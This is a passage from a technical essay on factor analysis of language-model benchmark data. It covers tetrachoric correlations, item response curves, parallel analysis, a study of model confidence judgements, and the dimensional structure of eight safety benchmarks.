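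All of these comparisons can mislead if the item response curve has the wrong shape. Suppose a lenient judge passes a fifth of the responses that should fail, but only on the hardest items. The most lax models will still pass those items about 20% of the time, but the 2PL curve has to fall toward zero. The fitted curve flattens to compensate, and it misses in the same way on all the affected items. A second dimension with slopes on those items can absorb part of this shared error. It may even improve held-out predictions, because the same lenient judge also grades the new models.

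DeMars (2019), in *Revised Parallel Analysis with non-normal ability and a guessing parameter*, simulated one-trait data in which test-takers could pass by guessing. Analyzing these data with a model that had no minimum pass probability made false findings of a second dimension much more common. Including that minimum in the model reduced false findings, but in some conditions it also made real second dimensions harder to detect. A mildly skewed trait distribution had almost no effect on false findings.

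Choosing the curve from the data is hard when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the options separately for eight benchmarks. Adding a floor, or minimum pass probability, improved AIC only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and they suggest that lenient judging may explain it. But they had only about 170 models per benchmark, and their software sometimes found a worse fit with both a floor and a maximum pass probability than with the floor alone. An extra parameter can't worsen the best fit, so the software had not always found it. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the other seven benchmarks have no floor.

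### Slopes estimated from few models

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items. Evaluations of language models tend to have few models and many items, which affects the slope estimates most. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and with 29 models this happens often. Between 14% and 26% of the HLE items had slopes above 5, depending on the random starting values, and Sharma and colleagues capped them at 5. At a slope of 5, the chance of passing already rises from 8% to 92% over a single unit of the trait.

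Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the instability by randomly splitting their models into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest slopes in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Over ten random splits, the items kept an average of 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, so most of what made them look exceptional was due to chance.

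The team then added priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values unless the data strongly support the extremes. Retention rose to 68% and 76%. Each fit used only half of the available models, so slopes from the full pool should be steadier than these figures suggest, but slopes from a study with 30 or 50 models are less steady.

Unstable slopes make it risky to interpret a factor from its few highest-loading items, since those items are the most likely to rank highly by chance. When analysts simulate data from a fitted model, slopes that are too steep also produce difficulty factors that are too large, which could cause analysts to miss a real second trait.

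### What parallel analysis compares the data with

Even unrelated items correlate a little in any finite sample. If 100 models answer 60 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix averages about 3, although it would be 1 with an unlimited number of models. Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, allows for this. The analyst generates perhaps 100 random datasets with as many rows and columns as the real data but no relationships between the columns. The analyst then compares the first real eigenvalue with the typical first random eigenvalue, the second with the typical second, and so on, counting dimensions until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its random counterpart. Horn used the average random eigenvalue as the threshold, and many analysts now use the 95th percentile.

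Unrelated columns represent the hypothesis that there are no factors, so they are a reasonable comparison for the first eigenvalue. They are less suited to later eigenvalues, because someone testing for a second trait has usually accepted the first and wants to know whether one trait could have produced the data.

The difference matters for pass/fail scores. In the earlier example of sixty items that measure one trait at three levels of difficulty, the second eigenvalue of the phi matrix will be around 4 in a sample of 100 models, compared with about 2.8 for sixty unrelated items. Parallel analysis therefore keeps the second factor, which is a difficulty factor. Adding models makes this error worse, because all the random eigenvalues approach 1 as the sample grows. Parallel analysis then keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which gives three factors for these items.

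Some analysts shuffle each column of the real response matrix instead of generating normal random numbers. Shuffling keeps every item's pass rate, but it doesn't correct for difficulty factors. Those arise when items both share a trait and differ in pass rate, and shuffling destroys the shared trait. In the sixty-item example, the second eigenvalue of the shuffled data would still be about 2.8. O'Connor advises against using shuffled data with single items for this reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got 22 components by shuffling and treat that number only as an upper bound.

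A better comparison uses data simulated from a one-trait model, an approach Drasgow and Lissak proposed in 1983. The analyst fits the model to the real responses, uses it to simulate many response matrices with the same numbers of AI models and items, and processes them exactly like the real one. In the sixty-item example, the simulated second eigenvalue would also be around 4, so the difficulty factor would no longer stand out.

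Green, Xu and Thompson, in *Relative Accuracy of Two Modified Parallel Analysis Methods*, state the general principle that a test for the *k*th factor should compare the data with datasets that contain *k* − 1 factors. Methods that do this are called revised parallel analysis. The simulated scores must also go through the same pass/fail cut and correlation formula as the real ones, or the comparison will reflect differences in processing.

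*Searching for G*, a reanalysis of a short test from Raven's Progressive Matrices, illustrates the last point. The original researchers found five factors by comparing eigenvalues from tetrachoric correlations with eigenvalues from normal random numbers. The fourth and fifth factors had eigenvalues of only 0.18 and 0.10, against random values of 0.12 and 0.07. *Searching for G* calls this comparison highly inadequate. One reason to agree is that tetrachorics are noisier than correlations among continuous scores, so normal random numbers set the threshold too low. When the reanalysis used resampled data for comparison, the eigenvalues supported three factors or two components. But the eigenvalues of the real data also changed, with the largest component's falling from 6.36 to 4.09. Changing the comparison data cannot cause that, so the reanalysis must also have used a different correlation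 matrix, and it isn't clear which change reduced the count.

### A one-trait comparison in practice

The HLE study shows how much comparing real data with simulated one-trait data can change how a result is interpreted. Sharma and colleagues simulated 29 models, each with a single ability, answering 428 items, using slopes and difficulties estimated from the real data. They then computed four statistics on both the real and simulated responses.

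The correlation between a model's estimated ability in one subject and its ability over all subjects ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 for the four largest subjects. In the simulated data, the lowest of these four correlations averaged 0.82, so noise alone would account for the gap between 0.81 and 1. The gap is therefore not evidence of a separate ability.

A second statistic, the share of variance in the items' main components that subject labels explained, was 3.5%. In datasets simulated with a single ability, it averaged 3.1% and exceeded 4.2% only 5% of the time. A third statistic measured whether items from the same subject still correlated more closely than items from different subjects after the general factor was removed. It was also well within the range of the single-ability simulations.

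The fourth result didn't fit a single-factor model. For each pair of subjects, Sharma and colleagues correlated the models' accuracy in one with their accuracy in the other. The median correlation was 0.43, lower than in 99.4% of the simulated datasets. They conclude that a single reasoning factor dominates the benchmark, but that rankings shift between subjects more than a single factor would predict. Guessing may explain part of this, because the questions had between 2 and 21 answer options and the simulation used a 2PL curve, which has no minimum pass probability.

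They also simulated data with two or three abilities to see what their tests could detect. The most sensitive statistic detected them in 79% of datasets when the abilities correlated at 0.8, and in about a third when they correlated at 0.9. A negative result from 29 models is therefore useful evidence against clearly separate abilities but little evidence against closely related ones. Few studies of language models report this kind of calculation, and without it readers can't tell whether a trait is absent or the test was too weak to detect it.

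### How often the counting rules are right

Simulation studies disagree about which combination of parallel analysis method and correlation type works best, largely because they simulate different conditions. *Performance of Parallel Analysis in Retrieving Unidimensionality* concludes that parallel analysis isn't suitable for finding a single trait behind binary items, because its reliability was notably poor with Pearson correlations and limited with tetrachorics. *Assessing Dimensionality of IRT Models Using Traditional and Revised Parallel Analyses* (2023) is more favorable to parallel analysis. The traditional method, applied to principal components of tetrachoric correlations, did best on one-trait data. It also did best on data with several traits, except when slopes were low or the traits correlated at 0.8.

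Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the whole case for tetrachorics. They simulated 20 items that measured three main factors and many minor ones, cut the scores into pass and fail, and recommended ordinary Pearson correlations for counting factors. The table gives the estimated chance of finding exactly three factors when the factors are strong and uncorrelated and half the people pass each item:

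| Correlation | People | Traditional parallel analysis (95th percentile) | Revised parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson (phi) | 100 | 98% | 96% |
| Pearson (phi) | 1,000 | 96% | 62% |
| Tetrachoric | 100 | 86% | 86% |
| Tetrachoric | 1,000 | 71% | 29% |

Phi outperformed tetrachoric correlations in every row, but all the items had the same pass rate, as they also did in the condition with a 75/25 split. Difficulty factors can arise only when items differ in difficulty, so these simulations measure the noise that tetrachoric correlations add but not their benefit. The results support using phi when pass rates are close together, but they don't show that phi is safe when pass rates run from 10% to 90%.

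The revised method did worse with larger samples, despite having the better rationale. It tended to find too many factors, probably because a larger sample let it detect some of the 200 minor factors that Cosemans and colleagues had included to make the data realistic. The study counted these as errors, even though the factors were in the data. No version of parallel analysis did well with weak items. For 100 people and a 50–50 split on such items, the traditional method found the right number of factors 13% of the time with phi correlations and 2% with tetrachorics.

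Eigenvalues may be a poor basis for deciding how many dimensions to keep. *Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items* found that no index computed from them was accurate enough except under the most favorable conditions. The best index used local independence, the principle that answers to different items should be unrelated among test-takers with the same level of the trait. If jailbreak items still correlate among models that are equally strict overall, those items have something in common besides strictness.

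### How parallel analysis can miss a real trait

Parallel analysis can also find too few traits. Suppose ten continuous scores measure two traits, five scores each, and the traits correlate at 0.8. Scores for the same trait correlate at 0.70 and scores for different traits at 0.56. The eigenvalues are 6.6, 1.0 and eight values of 0.3, so the second trait is clearly visible. But if 100 models had ten unrelated scores, the second eigenvalue would average about 1.4. Traditional parallel analysis discards the second trait because 1.0 is below that average.

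This happens because the eigenvalues for ten scores add up to 10, so a dominant first factor leaves little for the rest, while random data have no dominant factor and spread the total more evenly. Simulated data with one factor of similar strength would have a second eigenvalue of about 0.6, and the second trait would pass that threshold.

Tucker and colleagues point out that data look more one-dimensional with five traits than with two, if all the traits correlate to about the same degree, because what the five have in common accounts for more of the variance. In their simulations, every index they tried became less accurate at telling one factor from several as the correlations among factors rose.

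Language models plausibly have correlated traits, since newer and larger models may be better at many things at once. On single pass/fail items, these correlations lower the number of factors found by traditional parallel analysis, while the difficulty artifact raises it. If the analysis finds two factors, one could reflect only item difficulty while a real trait is missing.

### Scores with more than two values

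The most direct way to limit the artifact is to have judges rate responses on a graded scale, such as one to five, which keeps information that pass/fail scoring discards. Analysts can then use polychoric correlations, which extend tetrachorics to several ordered categories. Graded scores also make the normality assumption testable. A five-by-five table contains 24 independent numbers, and the model uses only eight thresholds and one correlation, which leaves 15 to check it. But graded scores can still produce the artifact if analysts treat them as continuous. O'Connor notes that rating scales often cause as much trouble as pass/fail items, and a five-point scale on which nearly every response gets a 5 is close to binary.

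Evaluators can also ask a model the same question many times and record how often it passes. This is easier than with people, who remember earlier questions. Repeated testing can make a large difference where scoring is unreliable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses again from the same models, a typical model's scores changed on 25% of the items in TruthfulQA and 2.8% of the items in a benchmark with a more stable judge. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and its judge depends on a similarity threshold.

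Averaging over repeated runs removes noise, but the pass rate still follows a curve as the trait increases. The last section described an item that 10% of people pass, with a linear loading of 0.41 and a quadratic loading of 0.26. Without any noise, those loadings would rise to about 0.84 and 0.53, so an ordinary factor analysis of average pass rates would show the difficulty factor *more* clearly. To avoid this, analysts can convert each rate to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are linear in the trait under the 2PL, or fit an item response model to the counts. Log-odds are infinite for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so the counts are easier to work with near the ceiling.

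On multiple-choice questions, some models also reveal the probability that they assign to each answer. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong scores. For each model and item they add up the correct answers and the probabilities to get a total $Y$ from $W$ observations, and choose the parameters that minimize

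$$\sum_{m,j}\Big[W_{mj}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\eta_{mj}}\big)-Y_{mj}\,\eta_{mj}\Big]$$

where $\eta_{mj}$ is the 2PL's $a_j(\theta_m-b_j)$ multiplied by a scaling constant. For right-or-wrong scores this is the usual fitting criterion, and the extension allows fractions in place of zeros and ones. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 no longer looks the same as one that gives it 0.99.

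The method assumes that a model's stated probability and its rate of correct answers have the same expected value. This assumption may fail if the two come from different prompts, or if a model reasons before answering. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong scores from another for the same general-knowledge test, and estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. In a factor analysis of the pooled data, that shift could produce a method factor that researchers mistake for a trait. Their simulations also showed that adding noisy binary scores to precise probabilities can make estimates worse if both get equal weight.

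Probabilities are harder to use for behaviors such as refusal, because no single answer option captures the many ways a model can word a refusal. Repeated sampling is the closest substitute. Neither approach increases the number of models, which is what limits the precision of the item parameters.

### Four checks for any study

| Method | Question it can answer | Main assumptions | Typical failures |
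|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrachoric correlations | Do factors found with phi disappear after correcting for pass rates? | Jointly normal tendencies, no guessing | Empty cells, noisy estimates, negative eigenvalues |
| Item response models | Do extra traits improve predictions when each item has its own curve? | The right shape of curve, enough models | Unstable slopes, a wrong curve that looks like a trait |
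| Parallel analysis with unrelated or shuffled data | Do the items have anything in common? | No relationships under the null hypothesis | Keeps difficulty factors, drops correlated traits |
| Parallel analysis with one-trait data | Do the data depart from what one trait would produce? | A correct one-trait model, identical processing | False traits from a wrong curve, low power with few models |

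To judge a reported profile, a reader first needs to know who or what scored the responses, where the line between pass and fail lay, and how widely pass rates varied. If they varied a lot, Bernstein's comparison of average pass rates across factors will show whether the factors correspond to difficulty.

The next thing to check is which measure of association a study uses. Phi coefficients need cautious interpretation when pass rates vary between items. For tetrachoric correlations, the relevant details are the number of models, the number of empty cells and any smoothing. Some studies correlate whole benchmark scores instead of items. These scores are less noisy, but benchmarks can also differ in difficulty, so the same caution applies.

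Interpreting a factor count also requires knowing the assumptions behind the null data. A report that three factors "exceeded chance" often means only that they exceeded what unrelated items would produce. Evidence for a second trait requires a comparison with data simulated from a single trait, using the same pass rates, the same number of models and a plausible item response curve. A study that finds only one trait should report how often its method would have detected two.

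The last check is whether the result replicates under another scoring method. Suppose evaluators have kept graded ratings and move the line between pass and fail, so that some hard items become easy ones. A difficulty factor should regroup the items according to their new pass rates, while a trait should stay with the same items. Tucker congruence, a measure of similarity between two sets of loadings *x* and *y*, puts a number on this:

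$$\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2\,\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the two patterns are identical. Moving the cutoff tests only for effects of difficulty, because the ratings still come from the same judge. To find out whether the judge created the factor, evaluators need a different judge to score the same responses.

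## Yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models

Before a language model attempts a question, some systems ask whether it expects to answer correctly and use the reply to decide which model should handle the question. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) collected such predictions from 20 models. They used tetrachoric correlations to test whether each model's predictions reflect its own abilities or an estimate of question difficulty that all the models share.

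Six benchmarks supplied between 421 and 1,000 questions each. Moran and Whiting removed the Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading test, and the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, so models had to judge whether they could answer from memory. The LegalBench questions asked whether a contract contained a certain kind of clause. MathBench and OmniMath cover competition mathematics, and SciCode covers scientific programming. For every question, each model wrote a brief explanation and then answered yes or no to whether it could answer correctly.

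### Models as columns

Factor analysts usually correlate items across test-takers. Moran and Whiting instead correlated models across questions, treating the models as variables and the questions as cases. A model's yes-rate, the share of questions for which it outputs "yes" when asked whether it can answer, corresponds to an item's pass rate.

A practical advantage of this layout is that each correlation rests on hundreds of questions, whereas each one in the HLE study rested on only 29 models. But the layout also changes what a factor means. A factor is now a way in which the questions differ, and a model's loading shows how closely its answers follow that difference. Finding one factor means that the models agree on which questions look hard, not that they differ in only one respect. If they agreed completely, though, they would differ only in how hard a question has to look before they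 answer no.

Yes-rates varied too much for phi to be useful for this purpose. On every benchmark, the most and least confident models were several standard deviations apart on the normal scale that tetrachoric correlations use for thresholds. For example, a gap of three standard deviations would separate yes-rates of 7% and 93%, and phi between two such models can't exceed about 0.07. An analyst using phi would probably find one factor for the models that often say yes and another for those that rarely do, and might conclude that the two groups judge questions by different cues.

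Moran had already encountered this problem in *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the project that covers 19 models and only SQuAD. It rejects ordinary principal component analysis because the method "invents phantom dimensions" on binary data.

### One factor and twenty thresholds

Moran and Whiting used the shuffling version of parallel analysis to decide which eigenvalues exceeded chance. They shuffled each model's answers across the questions 100 times, which kept the model's yes-rate the same, and set the threshold at each rank to the 95th percentile of the resulting tetrachoric eigenvalues.

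The table gives the two largest eigenvalues of the real data, divided by the number of models so that all 20 add up to 1:

| Benchmark | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.55 | 0.29 | 1.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.17 | 2.81 |
| LegalBench | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| MathBench | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| OmniMath | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.70 |
| SciCode | 0.37 | 0.18 | 2.03 |

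Moran and Whiting conclude that a single factor dominates on the factual benchmarks (the first three rows) and that models differ mainly in their thresholds along it. Their main example is SQuAD, where the earlier analysis found that models with middling yes-rates loaded above 0.9 on the first factor, so their answers followed nearly the same ordering of questions.

The eigenvalues alone don't establish that there is only one factor. LegalBench's second factor is almost as large as its first, and the first factor is more dominant on MathBench and SciCode than on SQuAD. The one-factor conclusion therefore depends on showing that the second factor doesn't reflect a real difference in how models judge questions.

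### Loadings that follow the yes-rate

Moran and Whiting begin their argument against the second factor with the loadings on the first. When they plotted each model's loading against its threshold, the points formed an arch, with the highest loadings for models that said yes about half the time and lower loadings toward both ends. A quadratic function of the threshold explained between 63% and 95% of the variance in loadings on the three factual benchmarks.

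Moran and Whiting attribute the arch to a lack of information. Suppose two models each say no to only 20 of 1,000 questions. If their judgments were unrelated, they would both say no to 0.4 questions on average. If their underlying tendencies correlated at 0.5, that average would be between three and four. The estimate then depends on a handful of questions. Brown and Benedetti (1977), in *On the Mean and Variance of the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient*, found significant bias when the smallest cell of the two-by-two table has a count below five, as it usually would for this pair. According to Moran and Whiting, the poor estimates lower the extreme models' loadings on the shared factor, and a second factor picks up the lost variance. They conclude that the data look more multidimensional than they are.

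This artifact differs from the difficulty factors that phi produces. With unlimited data and a correct model, tetrachoric loadings wouldn't depend on yes-rates, so the arch must come from either too little data or a wrong assumption. Random error from too little data is only a partial explanation, because it should mostly make the extreme models' loadings erratic, some too high and some too low, and the arch shows a steady decline. Bias from nearly empty cells could be another cause.

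Another possibility is that the extreme models respond to something other than how obscure a fact is. *LLM Metacognition* mentions that such models depart from their usual answer mainly on questions that are trivially easy or impossible to parse. A model that says no only to garbled questions is reacting to their clarity. Its low loading on an obscurity factor would then be accurate, and loadings would still vary with yes-rates. A high R² is therefore consistent with either this explanation or an estimation problem.

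According to the text of *LLM Metacognition*, shuffling the data produced a second factor that explained roughly 25% of the variance, with the same relative loadings as the 30% factor in the real data. However, a figure caption on the same page lists the dominant factor in the shuffled data at about 2%. That can't be right, because 19 eigenvalues average 5.3% of the variance and the largest can't be below the average. If the 25% figure is correct, it is good evidence that extreme yes-rates alone can generate a large factor.

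Even so, the shuffled data contain no first factor, so they are a poor baseline for judging the second. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) showed that in certain large datasets this kind of shuffling reliably detects large components but misses smaller ones. Moran and Whiting use three kinds of null data, none of which assumes a single shared factor. The missing comparison is a simulation of 20 models that judge the questions on one common scale and have the same yes-rates as the real models. If that simulation produced the same arch and a second eigenvalue near 0.29 on SQuAD, the artifact would explain the result.

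The earlier project also tried to confirm the shared factor by experiment. The researchers found the direction that separates yes from no in the internal activations of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and shifted the activations along it by varying amounts. For each of the 19 target models, they looked for the shift that best reproduced its answers. The best shift closely tracked the target's threshold (R² = 0.78), and agreement with the targets' answers reached roughly 80%.

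Much of this would happen even without a shared ordering of questions. A stronger push makes Mistral-7B answer yes more often, so the best match for a model that often answers yes will nearly always be a strong push. Agreement should also be compared with chance, because two unrelated sets of answers that are each 90% yes agree on 82% of the questions. The experiment shows that a single adjustment can move a model's yes-rate across a wide range, but it is weaker evidence that all the models order the questions in the same way.

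### Where the correction fails

The tetrachoric matrices for SciCode and OmniMath had negative eigenvalues, and Moran and Whiting report in an appendix that the MathBench matrix did too. They treat the results for all three reasoning benchmarks as exploratory. Debelak and Tran point out that when a matrix has negative eigenvalues, its other eigenvalues can't be read as shares of explained variance. SciCode's 0.37 is therefore not comparable with MMLU-Pro's 0.48, and we can't tell from the bottom three rows of the table whether reasoning tasks involve one factor or several.

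*LLM Metacognition* had argued that such failures are a useful warning, because false assumptions would produce strongly negative eigenvalues. But sampling error can produce them too, and a matrix without negative eigenvalues can still come from assuming the wrong distribution. The paper also defends the method by noting that a language model computes continuous scores before it gives a binary answer. That supports a continuous tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency is normally distributed across questions. In the later paper, Moran and Whiting call the normality assumption "almost certainly wrong".

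The mathematics questions had another problem, which changing the correlation coefficient could not fix. Some models trained to reason at length tried to solve a problem and reported the outcome as their confidence, instead of predicting whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting noticed this because MathBench was the only benchmark where differences in confidence between two equally accurate models still helped to predict which of them would get a question right. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The models had used two different procedures to answer the same yes-or-no question, which could create an extra factor (a method factor, in the terms used earlier) even if they don't differ in self-knowledge.

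### What the shared factor measures

Even where one factor describes the answers well, it may not measure what its name suggests. Moran and Whiting ran the same factor analysis on whether the models' answers were correct, and again found a dominant first factor on SQuAD. They then scored every question on both factors and found a correlation of 0.59 across all SQuAD questions. The correlation was only 0.23 after they dropped questions on which nearly all the models gave the same confidence judgement, nearly all were right, or nearly all were wrong. Part of that fall is expected, because removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation. Still, it suggests that the models' confidence judgements reflect a shared estimate of difficulty that is accurate mainly at the extremes.

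The thresholds are just as hard to interpret. They come closer than anything else in the analysis to a trait of the models, since a model that readily answers yes on one benchmark tends to do so on others. The median correlation between benchmarks was about 0.5. But across the 19 models in the earlier analysis, average confidence on SQuAD had almost no relationship to accuracy.

Answer style could explain some of the differences in yes-rates. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that language models lean toward answering "no" whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. In Moran and Whiting's prompts, "yes" always meant confidence. They note that any bias in the wording cancels out if it affects every model equally, but models may differ in how strongly they lean toward "no". A model's threshold would then reflect both its confidence and its tendency to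 answer "no". Asking half the questions in reverse ("Will you get this wrong?") would help separate the two.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that process images to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task as a percentage instead of giving yes-or-no answers. They then removed the part of both the predictions and the actual accuracies that the other models' average accuracy could explain. Across 26 open models, the average correlation between the remaining parts was only 0.12, and the confidence interval included zero. Binary scoring can't have caused this result, so the result supports Moran and Whiting's main conclusion that stated confidence contains little that is specific to the model.

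But Kim and Moon found more information about individual models in the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. Using five questions per kind of task, and without knowing which answers were right, they found that these probabilities correlated at 0.26 with model-specific strengths and weaknesses. The correlation was 0.13 for the confidence that models stated in words right after answering, so the information was largely missing from what they said. A factor analysis of yes-or-no statements can count the dimensions of the statements, but the underlying probabilities may have more.

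These results can't show how many traits a behavioral profile should have. Every prompt asked about the same disposition, so the analysis could not have found, for example, that refusal and sycophancy are separate traits. Even for confidence, the number of ways in which models differ depends on the table of yes-rates for 20 models on six benchmarks. If all six yes-rates correlated with each other at 0.5, one factor would describe them well, but the median correlation could also be 0.5 if confidence about law and confidence about mathematics were less closely related than the other pairs.

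The arch in the loadings matters more directly for profiles. Safety items that nearly every model passes resemble models that nearly always say yes, and their loadings are the least reliable after a switch from phi to tetrachoric correlations. Evaluators who have made the switch can plot each item's loading against its threshold, as Moran and Whiting did for their models. If the loadings vary with the pass rates, evaluators should name a second factor only if a one-trait simulation does not reproduce it.

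## Eight safety benchmarks and three reported traits

The confidence study asked every model one kind of question, so it could not compare traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids repeating common falsehoods. They collected one response per model and prompt, then dropped the prompts that every model passed or every model failed, leaving 5,067 items with binary scores. Of the 192 models, 169 answered all eight benchmarks. The factor analysis covers 134 of these, because a judge failed to return a valid score on at least one item for the other 35.

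| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Items | Reported trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harm | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harm | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harm | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
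| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity measure | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harm | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harm | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

A score of 1 means the model gave the response the benchmark rewards. For harmful requests, that is generally a refusal, but on OR-Bench-Hard it is an answer, because the requests only look harmful.

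### Eight scores instead of 5,067 items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave every model one continuous ability score per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations among the eight ability scores and let the factors correlate.

This analysis doesn't use phi coefficients between items, so their limits don't affect it. But averaging the items in each benchmark would not have removed the effect of item difficulty. Suppose 90% of models pass each item on an easy benchmark and 10% pass each item on a hard one. If both benchmarks measure exactly the same trait, and the tendencies behind any two items correlate at 0.5, the average scores on the two benchmarks would correlate at only 0.41, even with an unlimited number of items. A straight line fitted Wherry and Gaylord's easy and hard half-tests badly for the same reason.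 The 2PL corrects most of this distortion by placing the models on the scale of the trait itself.

The 2PL can't recover information that the responses don't contain. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted it to 1,000 hostile dialogues on which 67 of 77 language models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The 2PL spread those 67 over a wide range, placing models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 nearly five units apart. But the safer model gave only one unsafe response. On a log-odds scale, going from one unsafe response to two counts as much as going from 43 to about 82, so ability scores near the ceiling depend on a handful of answers. The priors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added limit such extremes. If two of their benchmarks were much easier than the rest, a weak difficulty factor could still remain,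 and comparing average pass rates across benchmarks would reveal it.

The first stage also assumes that each benchmark measures one dimension. If HarmBench measures several, its ability score combines them before the factor analysis begins.

### Two traits, three or more

Eight scores have 28 correlations among them. A one-factor model has eight loadings with which to reproduce them, and it explained 47% of the variance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues judged the fit with two standard measures. One is the root mean square error of approximation:

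$$\text{RMSEA}=\sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2-df,\;0)}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ grows with the gap between the actual and reproduced correlations, *N* is the number of AI models, and *df* is the number of correlations minus the number of free loadings. By convention, values below 0.06 indicate a close fit. One factor gave 0.32, a very poor fit. The other measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), runs from 0, for a fit no better than assuming the scores are unrelated, to 1, for a perfect fit. The usual minimum is 0.95. Two factors explained 69% of the variance with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97.

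The three-factor model passes the CFI test, but it has 21 free loadings for 28 correlations and should fit almost any data fairly well. RMSEA fell with each added factor but never reached 0.06, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to the small number of scores.

Parallel analysis, which compares the data with unrelated random numbers, gave three factors in one version and two in another. The three-factor version used eigenvalues matched to the method of factor analysis, which sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark, while the two-factor version used principal components, which include that variance. With 134 models and eight unrelated scores, the third principal component would have an eigenvalue of about 1.1 by chance. The principal-component version can miss a real trait that correlates with a stronger one, so its failure to find a third factor is weak evidence against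 a third trait.

The version that kept three may also be unreliable, because the random data contain 134 unrelated rows, whereas many of the real models are related. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found that refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them, although there were too few generations per family for a firm statistical result. If a dozen models from one developer behave almost alike, they count as far fewer than a dozen independent observations, and chance eigenvalues would be higher than in the simulation.

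To check the two-stage design, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items. They estimated the item parameters on four-fifths of the models and tested them on the rest:

| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain | Average probability of an observed response | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
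| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

The fourth column converts the log-likelihood to a geometric mean probability per response, across all 677,370 responses. A second dimension clearly improves the fit, but it makes a typical response only slightly more predictable, because much of that predictability comes from how often models in general pass the item.

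The criteria again disagree on the number of dimensions. BIC is lowest at two. Held-out prediction was still improving at four, the most that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried, but each added dimension helped less, and quirks shared by related models may account for some of the improvement. Their item-level permutation test allows up to 22 dimensions, so it hardly narrows the range. They treat "at least two latent abilities" as the robust conclusion and use three to describe additional structure. The evidence supports that wording, because every method rejected a single dimension. Some of those methods give each item its own difficulty, so uneven pass rates are unlikely to explain the result.

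The benchmarks do not divide neatly into the three groups. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at only 0.01, so if AHB depended only on strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, their scores would be almost unrelated. Instead, they correlate at −0.56, slightly stronger than the positive correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, the pair that defines the truthfulness factor. At least one of AHB and TruthfulQA must therefore depend on more than its own factor. AHB tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in an unusual literary or scholarly style. Perhaps models with more knowledge are better both at rejecting misconceptions and at understanding such requests, and so comply more often, but nobody has tested this.

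### A single threshold for refusing

Refusal strictness shows the clearest pattern of correlations. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with answering the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to show more over-refusal, the evaluators' term for refusing harmless requests.

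If all three benchmarks measured a single safety trait, in which more was always better, unequal pass rates could weaken the correlations between them but could not make them strongly negative. The average loadings in the one-dimensional item-level model also differ in sign, at 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. A single trait summarizing these benchmarks would have to be called strictness, since models that score high on it do worse on harmless requests.

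A single cutoff would explain the pattern. Suppose every model ranks requests in the same order by how harmful they look and refuses those above a cutoff, and models differ only in where that cutoff is. A model with a lower cutoff refuses more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that look harmful. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would then be perfectly opposed.

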